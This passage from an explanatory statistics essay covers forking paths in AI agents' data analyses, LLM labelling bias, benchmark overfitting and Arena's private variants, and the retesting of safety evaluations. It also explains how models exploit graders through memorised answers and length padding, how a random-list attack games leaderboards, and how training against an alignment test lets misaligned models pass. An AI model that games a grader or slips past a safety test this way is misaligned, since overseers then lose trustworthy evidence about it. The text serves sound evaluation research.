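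Readers of an AI-written report should check whether its conclusion follows from the estimates. A preregistered plan for an agent should specify both the statistical model and the rule for drawing a conclusion from the results.

### Agents without an opinion

Agents also disagree when nobody gives them a belief. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data on SPY, a large fund that tracks the American stock market, and asked them to test six hypotheses. One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it had fallen by almost 5% a year. Both answers are correct, since the price of a share roughly doubled over the period. The agents within each group agreed almost perfectly.

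As Engzell said of the immigration study, people who choose different measures are testing different hypotheses. But the instructions defined the quoted spread exactly, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen.

The choices also depended on which model the agent ran on. To measure how efficiently the market sets prices, 87% of the agents on Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, which measures whether one price change predicts the next. All of the agents on Opus 4.6, a larger model from the same company, used the variance ratio instead. A researcher who ran Opus 50 times would get 50 analyses that used the same measure, and could mistake the model's consistency for evidence of a robust result. *AI “Errors”* (2026) used AI models to repeat a finance experiment that 164 human teams had completed, and those models also kept to a narrow set of analyses. Their estimates varied much less than the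 human ones and, on complex tasks, differed from them systematically.

Gao and Xiao then tried two kinds of feedback. In the first, AI reviewers wrote criticisms of each report and the agents revised their work. Many agents changed their methods, but in no consistent direction, and the estimates varied about as much as before. In the second, every agent read the five highest-rated reports. The range of the middle half of the estimates shrank by 98% for the quoted spread but more than doubled for market efficiency, because the top reports introduced a measure of efficiency that agents then implemented in two ways.

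For trading volume, the five top reports were split between measures, and 136 of the 150 agents switched measures. Of the 90 that had used dollars, 78 changed to shares, and of the 60 that had used shares, 41 changed to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were copying without judging whether the new measure was better. So where the estimates did converge, their agreement is poor evidence that they had become more accurate.

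### The m-value

The low cost of agents also makes it easier to find out what other analyses would have shown. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for this, the m-value, which measures how extreme a result is among the analyses that someone might have run on the same data. A p-value instead compares the result with what the same analysis would give on hypothetical data sets.

Let $A$ be a complete set of analysis choices and $T(A)$ the result it gives on the actual data, for instance an estimate divided by its standard error. Let $\Pi$ be a probability distribution over analyses without major errors. The m-value of a reported result $t_0$ is

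$$m(t_0) = 2\min\{P_{A\sim\Pi}[T(A)\le t_0],\; P_{A\sim\Pi}[T(A)\ge t_0]\}.$$

If the reported analysis is a random draw from $\Pi$, the m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, like the p-value in a trial of a drug with no effect. An m-value of 0.03 means that only 1.5% of analyses gave a result at least as extreme in the same direction, since that share is doubled to allow for both directions.

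To estimate the m-value, Miao and colleagues use a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they ran 20 agents with each of three personas (for, against and neutral) and kept every model the agents fitted, not just those they reported. After review, 4,392 models remained. The estimated m-value is twice the share of these models with results at least as extreme as the reported one, in whichever direction gives the smaller share. The reference set cost about \$100, and anyone can use it to judge other analyses of the same question. Models from the same run resemble each other, so calculating the estimate's uncertainty requires resampling whole runs.

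The central 95% of the results ran from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above. Miao and colleagues compared 897 analyses by the human teams with this distribution and found that 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human analyses and 17% among the agents' significant analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

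Another explanation is that humans and agents analyse data differently. About 20% of the human analyses used model types the agents never tried. If agents keep to a narrower set of methods, as in the finance experiment, an ordinary human analysis will look extreme next to theirs. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference set with Codex and got nearly the same m-values, but Alizadeh and colleagues found that models built by Claude Code and Codex resembled each other more than either resembled models built by humans. Agreement between the two tools therefore doesn't show whether their results are a fair standard for human analyses.

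In February 2026, before Miao and colleagues proposed the m-value, Hullman (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*. She had asked Claude Code to run a multiverse analysis of one of her own papers, and it summarised the results by counting how often the effect was significant. She argued that the alternative models "are not draws from a probability distribution", so the percentage has no clear meaning. Miao and colleagues do define a distribution, and they say that an m-value is only meaningful relative to it. But that distribution consists of whatever these agents tried under these prompts, so a model that ten agents fitted counts ten times, whether or not it is any good.

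An m-value doesn't measure whether an analysis is right. If most analysts ignore an important confounder, the one who adjusts for it will get a low m-value, and those who make the usual mistake will get high ones. It also doesn't detect moderate selection. On the immigration question, a result 5 standard errors below zero and one 2.5 above zero both fall within the central 95%, so a researcher on either side could report a highly significant result without attracting attention. For this question, the width of the interval is more informative than any single m-value because it shows that the data don't settle the matter.

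### When a language model labels the data

The agents in the studies so far analysed existing data, but researchers also use language models to create data, for instance by having a model read thousands of social media posts and mark the hostile ones. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt then become forks, because they change the labels and can change the conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues named this problem, which can be intentional or accidental, in *Large language model hacking* (2025).

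Suppose politicians from two parties are each hostile in 20% of their posts, and a researcher has 1,000 posts from each party. One model mistakes some of the first party's sarcasm for hostility and labels 24% of that party's posts hostile, against 20% of the other party's. The difference is about 2.2 standard errors from zero (p = 0.03). Another model or prompt might have labelled both parties' posts correctly. With ten models and ten prompts, the researcher can choose from 100 labelled versions of the same data.

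Unlike the noise in a drug trial, this problem gets worse with more data. With 10,000 posts per party, the same labelling error gives a difference of 6.8 standard errors, which would survive a Bonferroni correction for a million tests. Corrections for multiple testing assume that each test has a known error rate when there is no effect, and biased labels break that assumption. The researcher needs people to label a random sample of posts from each party, so that she can check whether the model makes more mistakes on one party's posts.

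An ordinary preregistration that names the model and the prompt doesn't prove that the researcher hadn't already tried them. If the model is already available, she could have run the study in an afternoon and then filed the plan that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah proposed a solution in June 2026: the researcher preregisters her analysis for the first eligible model that a developer releases afterwards. Because nobody outside the developer can use that model yet, she can't have tested her prompt on it.

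In their tests this blocked about 73% of attempted hacks, and in a preregistered trial it blocked six of seven. With only seven attempts, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%. Some hacks can be expected to survive because a new model may share many of its predecessor's errors, so a prompt that misleads the old model may well mislead the new one.

The plan has to define "eligible" strictly enough that only one model qualifies, and readers must be able to find any other plans the researcher filed for the same model. Blocking a hack also doesn't make the labels correct, because an honest researcher who commits to the next model will still get a wrong answer if that model misreads one party's posts.

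### Logged search and held-out data

Economists can't always wait for something new to happen, and often want an agent to explore. An approach from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, published in August 2026, is to let the agent search, log what it tries, and then check the result on data held out from the search.

The log lists the analyses the agent ran, which the shirt study lacked, so a researcher can correct for the models the agent fitted. That correction leaves out models the agent would have tried if its early results had been different, unless she reruns the whole search on shuffled data. The held-out check avoids this problem because only one model is tested on the held-out data, however many the agent tried on the rest. If there is no real effect and the held-out data are independent of the rest, that model has a 5% chance of passing.

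The drawback is a smaller sample. A test with 80% power on the full data has about 51% power on half of it.

The held-out data also have to be independent of the data used in the search. In the immigration survey, setting aside a random half of the respondents would help very little, because both halves would contain the same countries with the same immigration figures. A chance pattern among the 107 combinations of country and year would appear in both. The researcher would have to hold out whole countries or a later survey, which leaves little data for either the search or the test. Even then, a confounder that affects every country will produce the same false effect in the held-out countries.

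Logs can also be incomplete. At \$1.68 a run, a researcher can start 20 agents and submit only the log of the one whose result she likes. To prevent this, someone other than the researcher would have to keep the logs, as a registry does with plans. The agents must also have no access to the held-out data. Gao and Xiao isolated their agents from each other after a trial run in which agents could see one another's output through the shared file system.

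A check against held-out data works only once. If the researcher sends the agent back to search whenever its result fails the check, the held-out data become part of the search.

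## AI evaluation: choosing the best score and repeating tests until they pass

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a way of scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model, and then often use the same benchmarks to report how good the chosen version is. If they pick a version because of its score, that score is probably too high. Sending an agent back to search after it fails a held-out check causes the same problem.

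### The best of 25 variants

Suppose a developer has 25 variants of a model, all of which would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and tests each one on 500 questions. The standard error of a single score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205,$$

or about 2 percentage points. The highest of 25 independent scores lies on average 1.97 standard errors above the true value, so the best variant will score about 74%. The developer gains four points by choosing among equally good models.

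The variants usually answer the same 500 questions, so an easy set raises all their scores together. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the overstatement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to two points. Readers of a published score seldom know the correlation or the number of variants, so they can't work out how much to subtract. The developer can avoid the problem by testing the highest-scoring variant on 500 new questions.

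The same bias arises when developers keep one model and search for the best prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates two things a developer might want to know, how good the winning prompt is and how good a prompt the search typically finds for a given budget. The winning prompt's score on the questions used in the search measures neither. The paper's method repeatedly splits the questions in two, using one part to choose a prompt and the other to test it.

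### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The organisers turn these votes into scores. On the usual scale for such scores, if $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the scores of models A and B,

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Ignoring ties, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its votes against the other model, and a model with a 17-point lead should win 52%.

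Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested several anonymous model variants at once and published only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose.

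To see how much chance could affect a score, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is within the expected error. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this error. The intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much error, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high on average.

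More votes reduce the noise. LMArena estimates that choosing the best variant adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects this gain to disappear as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, since testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum. LMArena also objects that the gain depends on the spread of the simulated scores, which the researchers chose arbitrarily.

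Part of any gain may be real, because variants usually differ in quality and testing helps a developer find the best one. If both the true scores and the errors follow normal distributions, the factor by which the multilevel model shrank the differences between schools also gives the average share of the winner's lead over the average variant that is real. With a standard deviation of 20 points for the true scores and a standard error of 11, that share is about 77%. The best of 27 variants would then score about 46 points above the average one, with about 35 of those points real and 11 due to luck. LMArena is therefore right that helping developers find their best model is useful, but the winning score is still biased upward.

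Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several variants before a release. Arena now marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. New votes are the right remedy, but they correct the score slowly if the old votes still count. If the 3,000 votes used to choose a variant overstate its score by 11 points, adding 2,000 new votes only reduces the overstatement to about 7 points.

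Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the scores of all variants permanently and to limit how many a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena already publishes the score of every public model it tests, and nobody can stop a test once it has begun. But developers can withdraw an unreleased variant, and Arena shares that variant's results only with them. As with unregistered drug trials, readers can't tell how many disappointing results stayed private.

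### Why adaptive reuse is worse

In the earlier example, the developer built all 25 variants before seeing any scores. But developers often look at a score, change the model and test it again on the same questions. This is called adaptive reuse, because the choice of what to test next depends on earlier results.

Without adaptation, a test set can support a surprising number of comparisons. For $k$ models fixed in advance and $n$ independent questions, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

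$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

A union bound adds up the error probabilities of the $k$ models, as the Bonferroni correction does. With 10,000 questions and 95% confidence, a single model's score is within 1.4 percentage points of its true value. With a thousand models, all the scores are within 2.3 points of their true values, and with a million, they are all within 3.0 points.

This guarantee fails when someone uses earlier scores to choose later submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies how someone could use the scores of a machine learning competition to cheat. In a simple version of such an attack, a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and the attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list scores close to 50%. The attacker reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all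 the lists. The resulting list scores about 60%, although the attacker knows nothing about the subject and would get only 50% on new questions.

This works because every list now agrees with the secret answers slightly more than half the time, about 50.4% on average, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With $k$ random lists, the final score is about $\Phi(0.8\sqrt{k/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An attacker who instead picked the best of the 1,000 random lists would have scored only about 51.6%.

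An honest developer might do something similar by accident. If she tries hundreds of small changes and keeps every one that raises the score, the final model combines many chance improvements. Together, they may make its score overstate its quality by more than any one of them would alone.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a test set can remain reliable under adaptive use if it reveals little information each time. If everything an analyst has learned from the test set fits into $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ paths her analysis could have taken. Ten yes-or-no answers, for example, allow at most 1,024 paths. If the next analysis has a probability of at most $\beta$ of misleading her on any given path, the overall probability that it misleads her is at most $2^b\beta$.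 The shirt study had no such upper limit on the number of forking paths.

Thresholdout puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. She can use her training data freely, but when she wants to check a result, the program compares the result's average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, she learns only that they are close. If they differ, which suggests overfitting, the program returns an answer with random noise added. The noise makes the answer depend very little on any single held-out example, so she can't gradually learn the quirks of the held-out set. The number of checks the program can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out examples, as long as she doesn't overfit too often.

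The Ladder of Blum and Hardt is a simpler method for leaderboards. Whenever a new model arrives, the organiser follows three steps:

1. Compare its score with the best published score so far.
2. If it is higher by more than a fixed margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

With a margin of one point, the published score can improve only about 100 times between 0% and 100%, however many models people submit. In the attack above, very few of the 1,000 random lists would beat the previous best by a full point, so the attacker would learn almost nothing from the rest. In the worst case, the Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the organiser publishes every score, as the competition company Kaggle did with minor restrictions, the error can grow with the square root of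 the number of submissions.

The drawback is that a developer gets no credit for a real improvement of half a point. The method also works less well if one participant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data required can grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Someone with 27 anonymous variants effectively has 27 accounts unless the organiser treats them as one. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the Ladder to each rank on the leaderboard instead of to each participant, so that it doesn't rely on account holders being honest.

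### Reassuring evidence from image recognition

These results describe the worst case. To see what had happened in practice, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that had been in heavy use for almost a decade. They followed the original image-collection procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models by accuracy stayed almost exactly the same.

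Recht and colleagues concluded that scores probably dropped because the new images were slightly harder, rather than because researchers had overfitted the old tests. Overfitting would have made recent gains partly illusory, so each extra point on the old test would have come with less than one extra point on the new test. They found that it came with more than one. A later analysis of over a hundred Kaggle competitions also found little evidence of severe overfitting.

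One explanation is that researchers mostly react to clear improvements over the previous best and ignore small differences, as if they were using the Ladder. Another is that models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, which leaves less noise to exploit.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the rule against tuning on the test set to see how much harm it did. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how fast the model learns. The team trained 36,000 image and language models. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of settings and compared the winner on the test set with the winner on a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10, the two winners were equally accurate in 48% of runs, and in those runs they were nearly always the same model. On a paraphrase recognition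 task, the winners were equally accurate in only 13% of runs.

The average gain from tuning on the test set was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and rankings barely changed when all the models were tuned this way. Fregonara and colleagues also report that the effect was statistically significant, but this means little because the measured gain can't be negative. The version with the best test score can't score lower on the test set than the version chosen by validation score.

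The experiment is reassuring about a modest search but provides less evidence about adaptive reuse, because the team drew the 30 combinations at random and earlier scores never influenced what they tried next. The language models were also small, with at most 142 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team acknowledges that a developer who tunes on the test set still has an unfair advantage over one who doesn't.

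### Many ways to be the best language model

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that the Ladder gives weaker protection when models compete on many tasks at once, as language models do. Suppose three models are tested on two tasks. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. Each is the best under some weighting of the tasks. With more tasks, more submissions can set a record under some weighting, and each new record reveals something about the test set.

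They prove that if the number of tasks is fixed, the test set only has to grow with $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. If the number of tasks grows in proportion to $\log k$, the test set may have to grow with $\sqrt{k}$, as in the general adaptive case.

They then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. Their candidates were random routers, programs that send each question to one of two existing models. After receiving feedback on thousands of routers, the attacker combined them by majority vote. With overall feedback, the attacker learned only when a router set a new record for average score. With task-level feedback, the attacker saw a router's result on each task unless an earlier router had done at least as well on all of them.

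| Benchmark | False winners, overall feedback | False winners, task-level feedback |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 61% | 100% |

A "false winner" came first on the questions used in the attack but not on held-out questions. Even the overall scores were often vulnerable, but the attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. Ordinary developers are unlikely to search like this, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development has the same effect. The attacks make ImageNet's good record weaker evidence about today's language benchmarks than it may seem, but they don't show that current rankings are wrong.

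A developer can exploit a test without any feedback if its answers are public. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a deliberately "cheating" version of BART, a small, old language model, beat the leading models on nine of ten tasks. On a set of legal questions it scored 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for the leading model. Corrections for multiple testing don't help here because the scores are not due to chance.

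Keeping the test private prevents this, but developers can still learn what kinds of tasks it contains. Truong, Wang and colleagues show in a mathematical model in *Strategic Evaluation* that choosing secret tasks at random encourages developers to improve broadly, since they can't predict what will count. But each round reveals some of the tasks, so developers gradually learn where to specialise. Using fewer tasks per round slows this learning but makes the scores noisier. They propose continually adding tasks that cover new abilities.

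### Correcting small comparisons between models

Many teams compare models on a few dozen questions of their own. If a team tests eight models with five prompts each, it has 40 combinations and 780 pairs to compare. The Bonferroni cut-off for each comparison is 0.05/780, or about 0.00006.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested how well the standard corrections work in such comparisons. The simulations had 3 to 20 models answer the same set of 15 to 1,000 questions, with a target family-wise error rate of 5%. The last column gives the share of simulations in which the truly best model differed significantly from every other model.

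| Correction | Error rate, pass/fail scores | Error rate, continuous scores | Best model identified, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 4.0% | 41.5% |

Bonferroni and Holm were stricter than necessary, with an error rate of 0.2% on pass/fail scores from only 15 questions. This is partly because the models answer the same questions, so the comparisons overlap. The Romano-Wolf method accounts for the overlap by resampling the data, much like the minP method, and then works in steps, as Holm does. Arawjo recommends it for 30 or more questions, except when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. On real benchmark data with only ten questions, Romano-Wolf's error rate rose to 7.8%.

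The choice of correction made little difference to how often the best model could be distinguished from the others. A team that can't tell its models apart would usually gain more from writing more questions than from switching corrections. According to Arawjo, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics, which is a bigger problem than a slightly conservative correction.

A biased grader is a more serious problem, as with the labelled posts in the previous section. When a language model grades the answers, people often check that it agrees with human graders and then trust its scores. Arawjo found that, for several common measures of agreement on five-point ratings, false positives were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". As with the posts, researchers can detect the bias by having people grade a random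 sample. They can also use that sample to estimate the bias and correct the comparison.

### When a model must pass every test

The direction of an error matters greatly in a safety test. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it passes $m$ tests, one for each danger. The null hypothesis in each test is that the model is unsafe in that respect, so a false finding means clearing an unsafe model. The probability of this mistake is at most α in each test.

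It might seem that running 50 tests would require a correction. But suppose the model is unsafe in at least one respect, say the one covered by test $j$. The developer clears it only if it passes all the tests, including this one, so

$$P(\text{cleared}) \le P(\text{passes test } j) \le \alpha.$$

This is the intersection-union principle. It holds no matter how the tests depend on each other, and adding tests can only make it harder for an unsafe model to pass. Frane's treatment with five outcomes was the opposite, because success on any one of them was enough for approval. The principle only covers dangers that somebody tests for.

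If each test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time and the tests are independent, a safe model has a 92% chance ($1-0.95^{50}$) of failing at least one of 50 tests. The developer could correct for this by making each test easier to pass, so that it wrongly fails a safe model only 0.1% of the time, but this would also make it easier for unsafe models to pass.

Suppose results follow a normal distribution and the test is just accurate enough to limit each kind of error to 5%. The easier cut-off would let an unsafe model pass 42% of the time. To keep that rate at 5% as well, each test would need about twice as many questions.

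### Repeating a failed test

A developer whose safe models almost always fail something will be tempted to repeat the failed tests. This may be reasonable, but it cancels the guarantee above. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing on each independent run, and the developer may repeat the test up to 20 times, it will pass at some point with probability

$$1-0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

This is the same calculation as for 20 tests of inert drugs, and it assumes that the result varies by chance from run to run. If the test misses the danger, the model will pass the first time, and if the model fails for a stable reason, repeating the test won't help it pass.

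A planned retest is different because its error rate is known. The table compares some possible rules, using the same normal distribution as before and assuming independent runs.

| Rule | Unsafe model passes the relevant test | Safe model fails at least one of 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 5% | 92% |
| One run, with an easier cut-off | 42% | 5% |
| One retest after a failure | 9.75% | 12% |
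| One retest, with a stricter cut-off for both runs | 5% | 34% |
| Up to 20 runs | 64% | practically 0% |

In the fourth row, the developer makes each run harder to pass so that an unsafe model still gets through only 5% of the time. This reduces false alarms from 92% to 34%, and a safe model would need only four or five retests on average. But the developer has to choose the rule in advance. If she runs a test once and it passes, but would have repeated it up to 20 times after a failure, an unsafe model had a 64% chance of passing from the start.

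The developer can also easily disguise a repeated test. After a failure, she might test a slightly later version of the model, reword the questions or replace the automated grader. Each change may be justified, but if she makes changes only after failures, they give an unsafe model more chances to pass.

How a developer should treat the best of several scores also depends on which direction of error is safer. Suppose she wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and she tries 25 prompts meant to get its best performance. Using the highest score tends to overstate the danger, which is the safer mistake. If she uses only one weak prompt, or the lowest score, she may conclude that a capable model is harmless.

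### What a safety framework must settle in advance

Several AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks that describe levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each company intends to take if a model reaches those levels. A framework is somewhat like a preregistration, because the company states what would count as dangerous before it has the results. How much this restricts the company depends on the details, as it does with preregistered trials.

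Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards if a model can solve at least 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the test contains 50 of them. A model that would solve 25% in the long run should trigger the safeguards, but it has a 16% chance of solving nine or fewer in a single run and so staying below the threshold. If the developer runs the test five times and may use the lowest result, that chance rises to 59%, assuming the runs are independent. If she must average the five runs, it falls to about 3%. A framework that specifies only the test and the threshold therefore allows the probability of missing this model to range from 3% to 59%.

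The framework, or a test plan filed under it, therefore also needs to state the model version, the number of runs and how to combine their results. It should specify how hard the testers will try to bring out the behaviour, including the prompts, tools and computing time they may use. For certain early releases, Arena requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and removes the score if they turn out to differ. This rule is even more important for safety tests, because further training can change how a model behaves.

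Government bodies in the United States and Canada have proposed that evaluators report confidence intervals and deal with the errors of automated graders, though Arawjo notes that such proposals often don't say which methods to use. Confidence intervals also can't reveal runs that the developer left out. To catch those, someone other than the developer would have to keep a record of every run, including any the developer stopped early, as with the AI agents' logs.

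## AI training: when search finds a flaw in the measure and not a chance result

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure. They also use scores to choose between training methods and between finished models. Like drug screening, these searches keep whatever passes a test. A bad candidate can pass by luck, as some of the inert drugs did in Colquhoun's example. It can also pass by using an exploit, which is behaviour that scores well because of a flaw in the scorer, without doing what the developer wanted to reward.

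Repeating the test distinguishes a chance result from a flaw in the measure. An inert drug that passed at α = 0.05 has only a 5% chance of passing a second, independent trial. A coding model that has stored the expected answers to a set of tests will pass them every time. Its high score is correctly classed as statistically significant, because chance did not produce it. Corrections for multiple testing limit how often chance produces a finding, so they have no effect on exploits. The biased labels on politicians' posts caused the same problem.

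Testing on fresh data exposes an exploit only if the new test doesn't share the flaw. New questions will expose a model that memorised the old answers, but not one that pads its answers because the grader gives longer ones higher scores, since the same grader will mark the new answers.

### Goodhart's law and stricter thresholds

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the two that correspond roughly to luck and exploits.

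Regressional Goodhart occurs because the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get some good players, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best. The winner's curse is an example of regressional Goodhart. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates into a range where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Longer answers may generally be better because they contain more information, but a grader that has learned to reward length will also reward 20 pages of padding.

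A stricter threshold helps against the regressional form. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a score that is the sum of a true value and independent noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of score adds a fixed fraction of a point to the expected true value. This is the same fraction by which the multilevel model shrank the differences between schools. Because it is positive, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, though the expected true value rises by less than the score.

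Exploits change this. In a hypothetical example, a developer scores 10,000 programs, of which 9,990 are honest attempts and ten are exploits. The honest attempts' scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and half of the variance comes from real quality and half from luck. The exploits score 100 every time but have a true quality of zero.

| Cut-off score | Honest programs that pass | Exploits that pass | Average true quality of programs that pass |
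|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,585 | 10 | 57 |
| 70 | 227 | 10 | 59 |
| 80 | 13 | 10 | 38 |
| 90 | 0.3 | 10 | 2 |

Raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 improves the selection slightly. Raising it further removes honest programs but keeps every exploit. Without the exploits, the average true quality would have kept rising, from 58 at the lowest cut-off to 71 at the highest.

Retesting the finalists widens the exploits' lead. The 13 honest programs above 80 averaged 83 on the first test, but they will average about 66 on the second because half of their lead was luck. The exploits will score 100 again. A developer who keeps the highest scorer after the retest is almost certain to keep an exploit.

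*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a separate group of cheats. It models the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large discrepancies are more common, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Whether a stricter threshold helps therefore depends on how often the measure is badly wrong, and a developer can't learn that from the scores alone.

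### Discarding failures and training against the test

A developer can use a test to reject models after training, or can train models to pass it. The two uses can give very different results.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. Suppose 10% of a developer's ideas for training would produce an aligned model, and she has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If she trains one model from each of 100 ideas, about nine of the ten aligned models will pass, and so will about nine of the 90 misaligned ones. About half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, by the same base-rate calculation as for the drugs.

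She could train one model at a time, discard it if it fails, and start again with another idea until a model passes. The model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average she will discard four or five models first, but the number discarded doesn't change that chance, because each new model is an independent draw from the same mix of ideas.

She could instead add the test to the training, so that the process adjusts each model until it passes. Suppose a small adjustment is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Training is very good at finding such adjustments, so the misaligned models that would have failed now pass too, and only about 10% of the models that pass are aligned. This figure is less certain than the 50%, because it depends on how training changes the models, and some adjustments might make a model aligned. But if training mostly teaches models to pass the test,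 she learns almost nothing from a pass.

The 50% comes from a good test and a fairly hopeful base rate. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Several weak tests can replace a strong one, but only if their errors are independent. A model would have to pass seven independent tests of this quality for its chance of being aligned to exceed 50%.

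### How the 50% erodes

Real developers don't draw each idea at random. They look at why the last model failed and change something. Suppose that, instead of discarding every failed model, the developer patches some of them until they pass, and that the patches never affect whether a model is aligned. If she patches a fraction $q$ of the failures, the share of passing models that are aligned is

$$\frac{0.09+0.01q}{0.18+0.82q}.$$

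Patching one failure in ten lowers the share from 50% to 35%, and patching half lowers it to 16%. Patching all of them lowers it to 10%, so the developer's own decisions had the same effect as training against the test, even though she never put the test into the training process.

Learning from failures can also help. If every model trained in a certain way fails, she can drop that approach and try others, which raises the base rate of aligned models. Changes do harm when they make a model more likely to pass without making it more likely to be aligned, and she may not know which kind she is making.

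Ideas from the same research community also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy and half of the ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none do. The average base rate is still 10%, and if the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if five models fail before one passes, the failures are evidence that alignment is hard, and the passing model has a less than 6% chance of being aligned. If the developer always continues until a model passes, her chance of getting an aligned model is only 18%, because if alignment is hard, a misaligned model will eventually pass. Anyone judging the model that passed needs to know how many were discarded before it.

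Running the test again on the same model is worse than training a new one. If results vary independently from run to run and the developer allows each model five attempts, almost all aligned models pass, but 41% of misaligned models also pass. The share of passing models that are aligned falls to 21%.

### When training against the test is better

It doesn't follow that developers should never train against a measure of alignment. The effect of a test is easiest to see in terms of odds:

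$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

In the original example, the odds that a model is aligned are one to nine before testing, and passing the test multiplies them by nine, so a model that passes is as likely to be aligned as not. Training against the test usually lowers the multiplier, but it can also raise the share of models that are aligned in the first place. If training makes the test uninformative, the result is still better than in the original example if more than 50% of the resulting models are aligned. If training only reduces the multiplier from nine to three, the share needs to be more than 25%.

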